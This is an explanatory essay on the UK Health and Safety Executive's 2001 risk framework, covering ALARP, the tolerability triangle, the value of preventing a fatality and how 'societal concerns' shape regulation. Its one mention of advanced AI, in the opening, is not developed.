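# Public concern as a reason to regulate when measured risk is low: the UK safety framework of 2001 and its bearing on advanced AI

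## How British safety law judges risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (R2P2, 2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator for Great Britain, decides what to regulate and how strictly. HSE's remit then covered the public as well as workers, and ranged from building sites to nuclear power stations and genetically modified organisms. Under this framework, HSE judges a hazard both by the risk to each individual and by the "societal concerns" it raises, which are roughly the threats to society and its protective institutions that would follow if the harm occurred. A hazard may therefore call for strict control even if it gives any one person only a small chance of injury. The framework predates modern artificial intelligence, but the same reasoning bears on advanced AI, which worries many people and whose risks nobody can yet measure well.

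Most of the method is older than the 2001 document. The legal test comes from a 1949 court case about the coal industry, and the scheme for sorting risks comes from a paper on nuclear power.

### The 1974 Act and "reasonably practicable"

In the early 1970s the government, with support from all parties, asked Lord Robens to chair a review of how Britain regulated risks at work. His committee concluded that adding regulations and inspectors could not make workplaces safe, and that the main responsibility should lie with the people who create risks and those who work with them. Parliament then passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which makes employers, the self-employed, manufacturers, designers and others (the "duty-holders") responsible under criminal law for protecting workers and the public from the risks of their activities.

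Most of the general duties require the duty-holder to act only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty, because nobody can guarantee absolute safety, and HSE also wants precautions to be in proportion to the risk. HSE applies the same test to the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The test of what is "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). By HSE's account of the judgment, a court weighs the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble that the precautions would require. The duty-holder may leave them out only by showing that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, so that the two are grossly disproportionate. The burden of proof therefore lies on the duty-holder, and it is not enough to show that the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. HSE also favours safety in this way when it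 drafts regulations. It sets no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross, so officials have to argue from the circumstances of each case how strongly to favour safety.

HSE has rules for which costs and risks to weigh when judging a precaution. The cost includes installation, upkeep and lost output, less any savings the precaution brings, such as fewer stoppages. The firm's ability to pay does not count. The risks weighed are those the duty-holder controls, so a railway company need not consider whether higher fares would lead some passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

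In most cases, HSE starts from "good practice" and no one calculates costs and risks. Good practice means the precautions already set out in official codes or recognised industry standards, and HSE assumes that whoever adopted them balanced cost against risk correctly at the time. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one, however briefly it is used. Costs and risks are compared explicitly mainly where no good practice exists, or for large investments.

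Regulations, Approved Codes of Practice and guidance add detail to the Act. Regulations are law, and some impose absolute duties. If an employer on trial has departed from an Approved Code of Practice, the court can find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Guidance is only advice.

### Hazard and risk

HSE uses "hazard" for a thing's potential to cause harm, and "risk" for the chance that it will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. Storing a flammable liquid is a hazard, and the risk depends on the quantity, how the firm stores it and who works nearby. Firms should first ask whether they can do without the hazard, for instance by using a safer substance, and turn to controlling the risk only if they cannot.

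The Act refers to "risks" and never to "hazards", and some critics argued that HSE should not regulate a hazard without regard to its probability. The Court of Appeal had already held in 1993, in a prosecution of the trustees of the Science Museum, that "risks" in section 3 of the Act, the section on the public, means the possibility of danger. It rejected the defence's argument that the word meant actual danger, because that reading would have made a preventive provision largely ineffective. HSE applies the court's reading to the whole Act. Where the consequences would be especially serious, or where nobody can say how likely they are, HSE may consider the consequences alone.

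HSE expects duty-holders to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, and the collapse of a sound building is not one of them. But it expects duty-holders at major chemical or nuclear sites to deal with even a severe earthquake, because of the harm it could trigger there.

### From the Sizewell inquiry to the 2001 text

The word "tolerable" entered British regulation through a planning inquiry. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on what levels of risk from nuclear power stations were tolerable for workers and the public. He held that the evaluation of risk should rest on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion.

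HSE answered in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992. Until then, HSE recalled, people had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Some experts thought the numbers were too difficult for the general public, and others thought open discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE argued instead that the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable, and that experts owe them the best technical advice available. Much of the later argument over public concern is about whether this view is right.

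In the paper, HSE distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating it. Accepting a risk means taking it pretty much as it is, while tolerating it means living with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to monitor it and reduce it where possible.

The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, invited comments on the paper and published them. Michael Barnes QC examined the paper at his inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, and his report largely accepted it as a clear and accurate account. By 1992 HSE was applying the approach to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits. In May 1999 it issued a discussion document, also titled *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the approach to every risk under the 1974 Act.

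HSE received more than 150 responses and described most of them as favourable. It published the final text in 2001, after public concern over BSE (the cattle disease), railway safety and food had strengthened demands for openness about such decisions. HSE used the revision to correct an impression that it was moving away from risk assessment. It wrote that assessments remained essential but should inform decisions, not dictate them.

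### The triangle and its limits

HSE draws the framework as an upright triangle divided into three regions. The higher an activity sits in the triangle, the greater its combined individual risk and societal concern.

The top region is unacceptable. HSE will rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless it can be modified to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The middle region is tolerable. People put up with risks there for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that duty-holders assess the risks properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically. The bottom region is broadly acceptable. Risks there resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further action to reduce them, though duty-holders must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

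The design is a compromise between three ways of setting safety standards. One gives everybody a right to a minimum level of protection, one balances costs against benefits, and one requires the best available technology. HSE found each inadequate alone. Rights-based limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Balancing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person, and it leaves out moral objections to an activity. Requiring the best technology would oblige furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In the triangle, the rights-based approach governs the top, costs and benefits dominate lower down, and technology-based standards supplement both throughout.

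For the risk of death HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries.

| Yearly risk of death | Meaning in the 2001 framework | An everyday comparison HSE gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit of what is tolerable for workers | High-risk groups in industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Any road accident: 1 in 16,800 |
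| 1 in 1,000,000 | Guideline below which a risk is broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike | A gas fire, explosion or poisoning: 1 in 1,510,000 |

The average person in the United Kingdom had about a 1 in 97 chance of dying in 1999 from all causes, so a one-in-a-million risk adds very little. HSE calls its risk limits guidelines for use with common sense and concedes that the two upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing (sea fishing excluded) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. These are industry averages and may hide small groups at much greater risk. HSE also says the upper limits rarely decide a case because hazards dangerous enough to approach them usually raise societal concerns, which often matter more in deciding whether the risk is unacceptable.

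HSE seldom calculates these individual risks for an actual person. It usually works with a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard. For radiation from a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the site's discharges. For a workplace chemical, it might be a healthy worker exposed for exactly forty hours a week. This stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the staff every few months to limit each person's exposure.

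### The value of preventing a fatality

Within the tolerable region, HSE often uses cost-benefit analysis, which requires costs and benefits in the same unit. It expresses the benefit of preventing a death in money, using the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). HSE used a VPF of about £1 million at 2001 prices, a figure the transport department had adopted for judging road safety schemes.

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is a price for small reductions in risk spread over many people. At a VPF of £1 million, a cut of 1 in 100,000 in a person's risk of death is worth about £10 to the average individual. If 100,000 people receive that cut, one fewer of them should die, and the £10 it is worth to each of them adds up to £1 million. The Health and Safety Executive warns against reading the figure as the value of a life. It is not what a court would award for a death, nor what society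 might spend on saving a particular person.

Suppose that 200 workers each run a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from a machine, and that a new safety device would halve the risk for 20 years. The device would prevent 0.2 of a death on average, worth £200,000 at £1 million per death prevented, before any adjustment for time. If it cost £150,000, the firm would clearly have to fit it. At £300,000 the device would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the firm would probably still have to fit it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The firm could refuse if the device cost £20 million.

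HSE discounted future costs and benefits by 6% a year but raised the value of safety benefits by 4% a year, on the view that people value safety more as they grow richer. A death prevented next year therefore counted for only about 2% less than one prevented now. HSE treats cost-benefit analysis as one input, and the final decision may also take account of wider political considerations and fairness.

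### Readers, status and successors

HSE wrote the 2001 text to explain its own decisions, not to give employers guidance on what they must do. An employer looks mainly at harm from its own operations and at what good practice requires, while HSE may also look at effects on society at large when it considers a new regulation. During the consultation, many duty-holders said they would like to copy the method, and HSE welcomed this as long as they allowed for the difference in scope.

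HSE later published *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Rick, 2004), a study of how well the document served its readers. According to HSE's summary, the researchers used a telephone survey to find out how widely the document had spread, then held interviews and focus groups. Rick concluded that it met its objectives for most readers but served some groups better than others, and recommended presenting the material in several forms and promoting it more. The study covered reach and openness, so it is not evidence of whether HSE's decisions were good.

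*Reducing risks, protecting people* is still current. On a web page updated in July 2024, HSE describes it as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks, and adds that it would not expect the average duty-holder to look at the document. HSE's remit has shrunk, however. Rail safety passed in 2006 to the body now called the Office of Rail and Road, and in 2014 the Office for Nuclear Regulation became a separate statutory regulator, which now covers both nuclear and conventional safety on nuclear sites. The Commission merged into HSE in 2008.

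The framework's use is now in dispute in the nuclear industry, where it began. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, called on the government to define the national standard for tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators. In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government called the framework a well-respected tool and said it was not reviewing it, but complained that the nuclear sector had moved towards excessive caution in applying it. The government pointed to ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, which is under 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in the UK receives each year from all sources.

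The government promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for nuclear use by June 2026. It also promised a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry, which it hoped to settle by the end of the year. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that, according to the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September 2026. ONR has consulted on new versions of the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases and expects to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

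## What the framework means by "societal concerns"

HSE can put a number on individual risk, but it defines societal concern, the triangle's other measure, only in words. The definition is a short passage that follows a review of research on how people see risk.

HSE divides the concerns that hazards raise into individual and societal ones. Individual concerns are about how a hazard affects a person, their family and the things they value. HSE notes that people may choose to run high risks but are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they have little control over, unless they think those risks negligible.

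Societal concerns are risks or threats that affect society and, if the harm occurred, "could have adverse repercussions" for the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day. HSE adds that these concerns often accompany hazards that could provoke a "socio-political response", for instance by killing many people in one event. Its examples are nuclear power, railway travel and the genetic modification of organisms.

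### Harm to people and harm to institutions

The definition has one strand about the harm itself and another about the institutions meant to prevent it.

HSE lists features that hazards that raise societal concerns tend to share. They could kill many people at once, the threat is hard to judge by intuition, and vulnerable groups such as children may be exposed. The risks and benefits also tend to fall unevenly, either between groups of people or over time, so that a later generation bears more of the risk. HSE says people are more averse to these hazards and more likely to insist on strict government regulation. A hazard does not need every feature to qualify. Elsewhere, HSE says irreversible consequences also make people demand a justification for a risk.

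The other strand is about trust. HSE expects the public to lose confidence in the duty-holder, the regulator and the government after a serious event, however unlikely the event was and even if the existing arrangements were very good. A regulator therefore cannot dismiss this kind of damage by showing that an accident is unlikely.

HSE's account of trust partly answers the objection that it may be self-serving for a regulator to count harm to its own standing as a reason to control other people's activities. Many people cannot avoid the risks of modern life, or can do so only with great difficulty, as when someone who fears food additives tries to give up processed food. They also cannot assess many newer hazards themselves, and their trust in experts is declining. They have to rely on bodies such as HSE for reassurance, which works only if people trust those bodies. On this view, the public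 loses something useful when it stops trusting the regulator. HSE also says that a prime consideration is how much money and time to spend on control relative to the total detriment society would suffer. It calls such decisions "intensely political" and says they are usually made case by case.

HSE is less clear about how the two strands fit together. Read literally, its definition requires a societal concern both to affect society and to threaten institutions. But two paragraphs later HSE describes the loss of confidence as "in addition to" direct concern about the people harmed, which suggests that concern about the harm can stand alone. A hazard that frightens people without threatening institutions would count as a societal concern only on the second reading.

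### Societal risk

HSE uses "societal risk" for the part of societal concern that comes from many deaths in a single event, the only part for which it offers a number. Analysts plot how often accidents at a site might kill a given number of people or more, and compare the curve with similar curves for other accidents and for natural disasters.

HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this criterion on Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to a large population. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

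An example shows why HSE needs this measure as well as individual risk. Suppose that 10,000 people live near a plant, all equally exposed, and that the only possible accident would kill 50 of them and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. Each resident has a 1 in 200 chance of dying if the accident happens, and so a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000. HSE regards an individual risk at that level as broadly acceptable, yet the plant is at the limit of what HSE would tolerate for society.

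HSE has no comparable figure for the rest of societal concern. It says there are no generally agreed weights for a child's death compared with an elderly person's, for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer, or for the fear of irreversible harm to future generations.

### Public opinion

HSE defines a societal concern by what would follow if the harm occurred, not by what people feel today. A hazard that few people have heard of could therefore qualify if an accident would cause an outcry, while a common worry might not if little would follow from the harm.

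HSE takes current public opinion seriously. It cites research showing that people judge a man-made hazard partly by how well anyone understands it, how fairly the danger is shared, and whether they can control it or chose to be exposed to it. It also describes the "social amplification of risk", a theory that public reaction to a danger can grow or shrink as news of it spreads. After an airline crash, for example, heavy coverage and quarrels between experts may make flying seem more dangerous. But HSE rejects "regulating slavishly" under such pressure, because a regulator that acts on a passing shift in people's values suffers serious consequences.

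HSE does not keep to this distinction throughout. It later writes of "allaying" societal concerns by reassuring people, and it treats support for new controls in a public consultation as reflecting those concerns. Both uses only make sense if a societal concern is something people already feel. The two meanings need different evidence, because a survey can show how worried people are now but cannot by itself show whether an accident would damage a government.

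Mansfield (2003), in *Gauging Societal Concerns*, adopted the second meaning outright, defining societal concern as "society's views, fears and expectations about a hazard or risk issue". He was working for the consultancy AEA Technology on a model commissioned by HSE. His definition does not mention institutions, and he treats society's concern as a collective measure of individuals' concerns. The definition is much broader than HSE's and removes most of the difference between individual and societal concern.

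### Precaution

Precaution addresses a different problem from societal concerns. HSE's policy is to apply the precautionary principle when two conditions hold, neither of which refers to public reaction. First, there must be good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal explanation, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. Second, the science must be too uncertain for anyone to evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue an ordinary risk assessment.

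HSE can therefore act with precaution even when the public is not worried. If scientists suspect that an obscure chemical causes cancer, HSE may assume that it does and require very strict controls. Public reaction can also be strong when the science is settled, as with train crashes, which engineers understand well but which still provoke a political response.

Better research can remove the need for precaution by showing how large a risk is, but it may do little for a societal concern, because people may still object to who bears the risk or distrust the company that controls it. HSE notes that high-quality assessments of new hazards often fail to reassure people who do not share the value judgements built into them. Its example is the controversy over a proposal to dispose of the Brent Spar oil platform in the ocean.

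HSE does not always separate precaution from its response to societal concerns. It lists giving extra weight to the consequences of hazards likely to raise societal concerns as one way its approach is "inherently precautionary". In a diagram of how it handles uncertainty, it also gives the need to address societal concerns as a reason to concentrate on consequences when the likelihood of harm is very uncertain. Both responses can lead to the same controls, and some features of a hazard, such as irreversible harm, can prompt either. But a regulator that calls a response to public anxiety "precaution" implies a scientific doubt that may not exist.

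### Testing the definition on particular hazards

Nuclear power fits both strands. A bad accident could harm many people, few people can judge the danger of radiation intuitively, and the waste passes to later generations. People near a power station bear more of the risk than distant users of its electricity. In 2001 HSE licensed nuclear sites, so an accident would have discredited the regulator as well as the operator.

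Genetically modified organisms fit the definition for other reasons. HSE stresses that their release might be irreversible and that the nature and scale of the risk are uncertain, but it cites no death toll. The irreversibility and uncertainty also make them a case for precaution. The definition also includes the expected political response, and HSE says that societal concerns about genetically modified micro-organisms are reflected in a high standard of control.

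Railway travel is a less obvious example. Trains are familiar, passengers gain directly from the journey, and a crash leaves no danger to later generations. In the late 1990s a passenger's risk of death in an accident was 1 in 43 million journeys, a number that would take about 59,000 years to complete at two journeys a day. The only feature on HSE's list that railways clearly have is the possibility of many deaths at once. HSE includes them mainly because of the institutional strand, the public and political response to a disaster, in which people may judge the total of many small risks unacceptable.

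HSE's contrasting example is bungee jumping, which raises less societal concern. Jumpers choose the risk for their own enjoyment, and an accident usually harms one person. HSE gives no fatality rate for it, but puts the risk of hang-gliding at 1 death in 116,000 flights, about 370 times the risk of a rail journey. So a much more dangerous activity can raise less concern. HSE notes that such activities are still often regulated to prevent needless risks. An activity may also come to raise societal concern because of the people involved, as canoeing did after four young people died on a trip at Lyme Bay in 1993.

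Public fear of lightning is not a societal concern on HSE's definition, because it falls outside the institutional strand. Many people fear lightning and nobody can control it, but in the late 1990s it killed only about 1 person in 18.7 million each year in England and Wales. It usually kills one or two people at a time, and no public body is responsible for preventing storms. If lightning killed a group of schoolchildren whose teachers had ignored a storm warning, any political response would be about the teachers and the rules for school trips.

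Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in some houses, is a harder test of HSE's definition. HSE puts the yearly risk of dying from lung cancer caused by radon at home at 1 in 29,000 in England, more than 600 times the risk from lightning. People dread the disease. But the deaths come one by one, long after exposure, and doctors can seldom tell which cancers radon caused, so no single event would set off a crisis. Because the definition depends so heavily on a political response, it may give little weight to a hazard that kills many people in this way.

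### Dread, distrust, unfairness and moral objection

Later writers often discuss public concern under headings such as dread and unfairness. These ideas appear at different points in HSE's text, but HSE does not present them as formal tests.

The framework covers dread in its discussion of weights, with cancer as the example, and in its rules for cost-benefit analysis, where HSE doubles the value of preventing a death from cancer. It does not list dread among the features that hazards of societal concern share.

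In HSE's definition of societal concerns, loss of trust follows an accident. But HSE also accepts that distrust can come first, since people's idea of a risk may include how far they trust those who create or regulate it. It says that a concern may be impossible to settle if most people believe that the control measures "will not always be observed", even when experts think the measures adequate. A regulator that people already distrust may therefore face more concerns and find them harder to settle.

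Unfairness has the clearest basis in the framework, because HSE's list includes the uneven sharing of risks and benefits. HSE gives the siting of a chemical plant or a waste facility as an example. It also attributes continuing concern about gas accidents partly to landlords who avoid the cost of safety checks and so endanger tenants, many of them young. Gas is a familiar hazard with a low average risk, so unfairness can evidently raise concern without the other features. But HSE does not take up every complaint about fairness. If people living near a proposed airport mainly object to falling house prices or a spoiled view, HSE may advise leaving the matter to the political system.

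It is uncertain whether a purely moral objection, with no expected harm to any institution, falls within the definition. HSE acknowledges that some people think certain hazards are morally unacceptable whatever the costs and benefits, and that people increasingly ask regulators to consider the survival of species and ecosystems. When HSE explains how it characterises a risk, it seems to list the question of whether society should "entertain" a hazard at all separately from societal concerns, but when it explains why an activity might be banned, it treats doubt on this question as a societal concern that nobody can allay.

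### Is the term too vague?

HSE commissioned research on these difficulties soon after it published the framework. *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* (Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen, 2002) aimed to put the understanding and management of such concerns on a sounder footing. The HSE summary of that report describes the term as "nebulous", hard to define concretely, and meaning different things to different people. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, also funded by HSE, calls the concept "somewhat elusive and nebulous" when introducing a review by the economist Michael Spackman.

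Mansfield tried to make the idea usable by scoring it. In his model, a group scores 26 parameters from 1 to 7, including whether people can avoid the risk, whether experts disagree and whether the industry has a poor record. The overall score is high only if three conditions are all met: the hazard has some quality such as dread, unfairness or lack of trust; people cannot make an informed choice to avoid or control it; and enough people feel that they, their peers or their values are at risk. These conditions are stricter than his definition, and lightning would probably score low on the third.

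The model still left it unclear what societal concern is. Mansfield had no hard data to calibrate it, and in the main trial HSE staff scored hazards such as railway collisions and a nuclear power station. He found the overall score less useful than the discussion that produced it. He showed two issues with almost identical totals, 5.22 and 5.20, but one score came more from dread and the other more from distrust of the available knowledge, so a regulator would need to respond to them differently.

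In a later article, *Societal concerns and risk decisions*, Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen (2006) asked where such concerns come from. They concluded that the causes vary widely and that the concerns do not always start with the public, although people often imply that they do. They also noted that politicians tend to want to accommodate these concerns, and that hazards can become very important in policy without much analysis to support this. Since the causes differ, so does the legitimacy of the concerns. *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, HSE's summary of another research report, adds that the concerns of different groups often conflict.

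Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen recommend "deep caution" in bringing societal concerns into decisions about risk, especially when the consequences for policy are large. They see methodological, political and ethical problems in doing so. Their argument reveals a gap in HSE's definition, which identifies a concern by the response that harm would provoke, whatever the reason for it. Anger at a company that hid a danger and alarm spread by a misleading campaign could both qualify. A regulator that followed their advice would have to find out who raised a concern, and on what grounds, before deciding how much it should count.

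HSE could reply that a scare can damage trust in a regulator no matter who started it. That is a good reason for HSE to take notice and explain the evidence, but a weaker reason to make duty-holders pay for further precautions, particularly when the scare rests on a mistake.

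## Where public concern enters a regulator's decision

HSE's decision procedure partly separates noticing a public concern from imposing costs on duty-holders because of it. In six stages, HSE decides whether an issue is one for it to deal with, defines and assesses the issue, examines the options, adopts one, implements it and evaluates the result. Public concern can affect the outcome at four points. It can start an inquiry, add weight to the consequences of an accident relative to its likelihood, justify a stricter legal instrument, or support a ban. HSE describes these effects in different parts of its text, not in a single list. The burden on a firm ranges from almost none for an inquiry to possible closure under a ban.

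Genetically modified micro-organisms, such as altered bacteria grown in a laboratory, are a useful example. HSE does not trace them through the whole procedure, but its general rules show what would happen at each stage.

### Starting an inquiry

HSE begins by asking whether an issue is mainly about health and safety at work. It says that issues reach it through information about new hazards, accident and illness figures, complaints that existing rules work badly, political moves in Europe, and "public perceptions that there is a problem to be addressed". Genetically modified micro-organisms could have reached HSE by several of these routes, because the technology was new, people were worried about it, and the European Community had issued a directive on it. HSE sets no minimum level of risk for public perceptions to count at this stage, so concern alone is enough for HSE to consider an issue.

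Because the 1974 Act is broad, HSE also receives issues that have little to do with employment. HSE gives the examples of golf courses, horse-riding establishments and pop concerts, where few people work but many could be hurt. Sometimes people press HSE to act simply because no other public body has suitable powers.

In the second stage, HSE decides what the problem is. It gives the example of old railway carriages. Their slow replacement could be a matter of transport policy, because shabby trains put people off travelling, or of public safety, because modern carriages protect passengers better. Different parts of government would deal with these two problems. Worry about genetically modified micro-organisms could be about whether they might escape and infect someone, or about whether scientists should alter living things at all. HSE has the expertise and legal powers to deal with the danger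 of infection.

When public perception and technical analysis differ on whether there is a problem, HSE says it may reconsider whether the issue is one for it to handle, and that it sometimes publishes a discussion document to look for an option people can agree on. An inquiry prompted by public concern can therefore end with better information and no new rule.

### Adding weight to consequences

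After defining a problem, HSE usually assesses the risk. Many workplace hazards are familiar and easy to judge, and accidents involving them would cause little public reaction. For these, HSE concentrates on the risk that remains to each individual after precautions are taken. When a hazard is new and unfamiliar and could provoke a socio-political response, the extent of societal concern becomes a major consideration in deciding whether to regulate.

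HSE also gives more weight to the consequences in an assessment when a hazard is likely to raise societal concerns, for instance because it could affect future generations or cause a major explosion in a built-up area. One kind of accident might kill 50 people once in 5,000 years on average, and another might kill one person once a century. Each causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, so a regulator who only multiplied likelihood by consequence would treat them alike. HSE's approach would call for stricter control of the accident that kills 50, though HSE gives no formula for how much stricter that control should be.

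For genetically modified micro-organisms, this approach would lead HSE to ask what an escape could do, even if assessors thought an escape improbable. When nobody can estimate the likelihood of harm, HSE constructs credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and bases the controls on them. The choice of scenario matters because a laboratory designed for the worst possible escape would need much more costly containment than one designed for the most likely.

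HSE has reasons other than public concern for looking beyond individual risk. Construction workers may think little of the danger from falling objects because it is familiar, and each worker's risk may be low, but so many workers are exposed that the total harm can justify a rule even without public alarm. HSE gives compulsory hard hats on building sites as an example.

### Choosing a stricter legal instrument

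In the third stage, HSE compares possible responses. It may do nothing, run a publicity campaign, enforce existing law more firmly, pay for research or propose new law. If it considers a new measure, HSE starts with the least demanding legal instrument and moves to a stricter one only if the first would not be enough.

| Instrument, from least to most demanding | What it means for a duty-holder |
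|---|---|
| General duties | Assess the risks and take whatever precautions are reasonably practicable |
| Guidance | Consider official advice, which has no legal force |
| Approved Code of Practice | Follow the code, or show a court that another method met the law |
| Goal-setting regulations | Achieve a stated objective by a method of the duty-holder's choice |
| Specific or prescriptive regulations | Use a stated method or meet a stated standard |
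| Process regulations | Notify HSE of the hazard, submit a written safety case, or obtain a licence |

Public concern can lead HSE to move up this ladder at almost every step. The general duties, guidance, codes and goal-setting regulations may each be insufficient if concern calls for explicit action, either for political reasons or to calm public fears. HSE also says that prescriptive regulations may be justified because they reassure workers and the public through "transparent measures and accountability".

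A stricter instrument may do little to reduce the risk. If every laboratory already followed good guidance, turning it into law would hardly change laboratory practice, and would mainly give outsiders better evidence that laboratories were controlling the risk. HSE accepts this purpose, saying that process regulations suit matters where people need to see that control is careful and explicit. This can help people who doubt that firms take precautions, but it offers little to people who object to the activity itself.

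Concern is also rarely the only reason for moving up the ladder. HSE's other reasons include a poor record of compliance, the requirements of European law and the wish to make competing firms bear the same costs. This makes the effect of concern hard to isolate, even in HSE's own example. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000 require laboratories to apply good microbiological practice and good occupational hygiene, and list 14 principles. Laboratories must also keep up with new science and technology. HSE says this high standard reflects societal concern, but the Regulations also implement a European directive with the same wording, so Britain would have needed legislation even if its own public had been unconcerned.

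The licensing of adventure activity centres after the Lyme Bay canoeing deaths is clearer evidence that concern can decide the choice, because HSE reserved licensing for activities that could put many people at high risk. HSE otherwise treats process regulations as a last resort because they take a lot of resources to run. It regards notification as the least strict of these regulations and licensing as the strictest.

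### Supporting a ban

HSE adopts an option in the fourth stage. For most hazards, it finds that established good practice is enough. It considers a ban when no available option would reduce the risk to a tolerable level. HSE says this can happen either because the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident in any reasonable precaution, or because it is impossible to allay societal concerns about the risk.

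Public concern can justify a ban even when experts do not think the activity dangerous. The public may doubt that duty-holders will always observe the controls, or that anyone should run the risk at all, and either doubt can be enough. HSE adds that "existing democratic processes and regulatory mechanisms" must establish what society thinks. A vocal campaign would therefore be insufficient, but HSE does not say what would be enough. Society's view could be established by a public consultation, a vote in Parliament or an opinion survey, and these might give different answers.

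HSE says that such bans are rare. It gives few examples and describes only one, a ban on employing people under 18 in certain work with lead. Bans are rare partly because technology can now control most risks, and partly because HSE can often reassure people by using progressively stricter instruments, up to licensing. HSE would therefore consider banning work with genetically modified micro-organisms on this ground only if strict regulation had failed to settle the public's doubts.

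Even when a risk is in the unacceptable region, HSE does not always end the activity. A ban may not be enough if the hazard is already widespread. Asbestos, for example, remains in many buildings, and workers have to remove it before demolition. HSE also allows exceptions for short periods, such as when emergency services take high risks to save lives.

### Implementing and reviewing the decision

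In the fifth stage, HSE puts the decision into effect, and whoever creates the risk usually pays for the precautions. To address societal concern, however, duty-holders have to take only the measures that HSE or the Commission has set out in regulations and the associated guidance. A laboratory working with modified bacteria must therefore follow the 2000 Regulations, but it need not survey its neighbours or judge how an accident would affect confidence in the government. HSE makes those judgements when it designs the rules, and the laboratory can find out in advance what it must do.

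This limit gives less protection to operators of major chemical sites, which come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Operators must therefore consider multiple deaths when deciding which precautions are reasonably practicable, even if HSE has not prescribed a particular precaution. This is consistent with the general rule because the requirement is in HSE's guidance. The requirement covers only societal risk, so operators need not allow for dread or distrust.

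Public concern can affect the outcome again at the sixth stage, evaluation. HSE says that it may change an earlier decision if societal concern has changed or if engineers find a better precaution. New public concern about modified micro-organisms, for example, could lead HSE to ask whether the accepted practice was still good enough.

HSE could in principle relax or withdraw a rule once the concern behind it had faded, but doing so could be difficult because HSE tries to maintain or improve existing standards whenever it replaces legislation or guidance. The 1974 Act requires this when the Commission modernises older laws, and HSE does the same elsewhere as a matter of policy.

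### Brakes on the influence of concern

HSE's warning against "regulating slavishly" matters more because rules are difficult to withdraw. HSE describes people pressing regulators to act quickly and decisively, often after seeing graphic images of harm. But a regulator cannot know at the time whether a concern will last, and HSE offers no test for judging this.

HSE's main safeguard is to take time over the decision. It consults interested groups at every stage and publishes proposals for comment, and other bodies often make the final decision. In 2001 HSE advised the Commission, which made proposals to ministers. These steps may show whether a concern survives debate, but HSE says it may skip some of them when it needs to act quickly. Pressure for speed is usually greatest just after a disaster, which is also when a regulator is most likely to overreact.

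HSE can also limit the influence of public concern by leaving some objections to Parliament or other political bodies, as it may when people object to an airport mainly because of house prices or the view. Alternatively, it may examine only the safety measures and not whether the activity should take place. It did this with nuclear power stations, considering the safeguards and leaving Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Under the same division of work, HSE would judge how well a laboratory contains its organisms, and Parliament would deal with the ethics of genetic modification.

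This practice is hard to reconcile with HSE's rule on bans, under which widespread doubt about whether to run a risk at all can count towards a ban. HSE may mean that it acts on such doubts only after democratic bodies have endorsed them, but it does not say so clearly. Whether HSE should leave moral objections to Parliament is a separate question.

HSE also considers whether responding to public concern would create other risks. Banning one solvent may lead firms to use a more dangerous one, and extracting fumes from a workshop may expose the people living nearby. HSE therefore compares the reduction in the risk that worries people with any increase in other risks. It does not extend the comparison to all public spending. When it considers whether a railway company should invest in safety, for example, it leaves the government to decide whether the National Health Service could make better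 use of the money.

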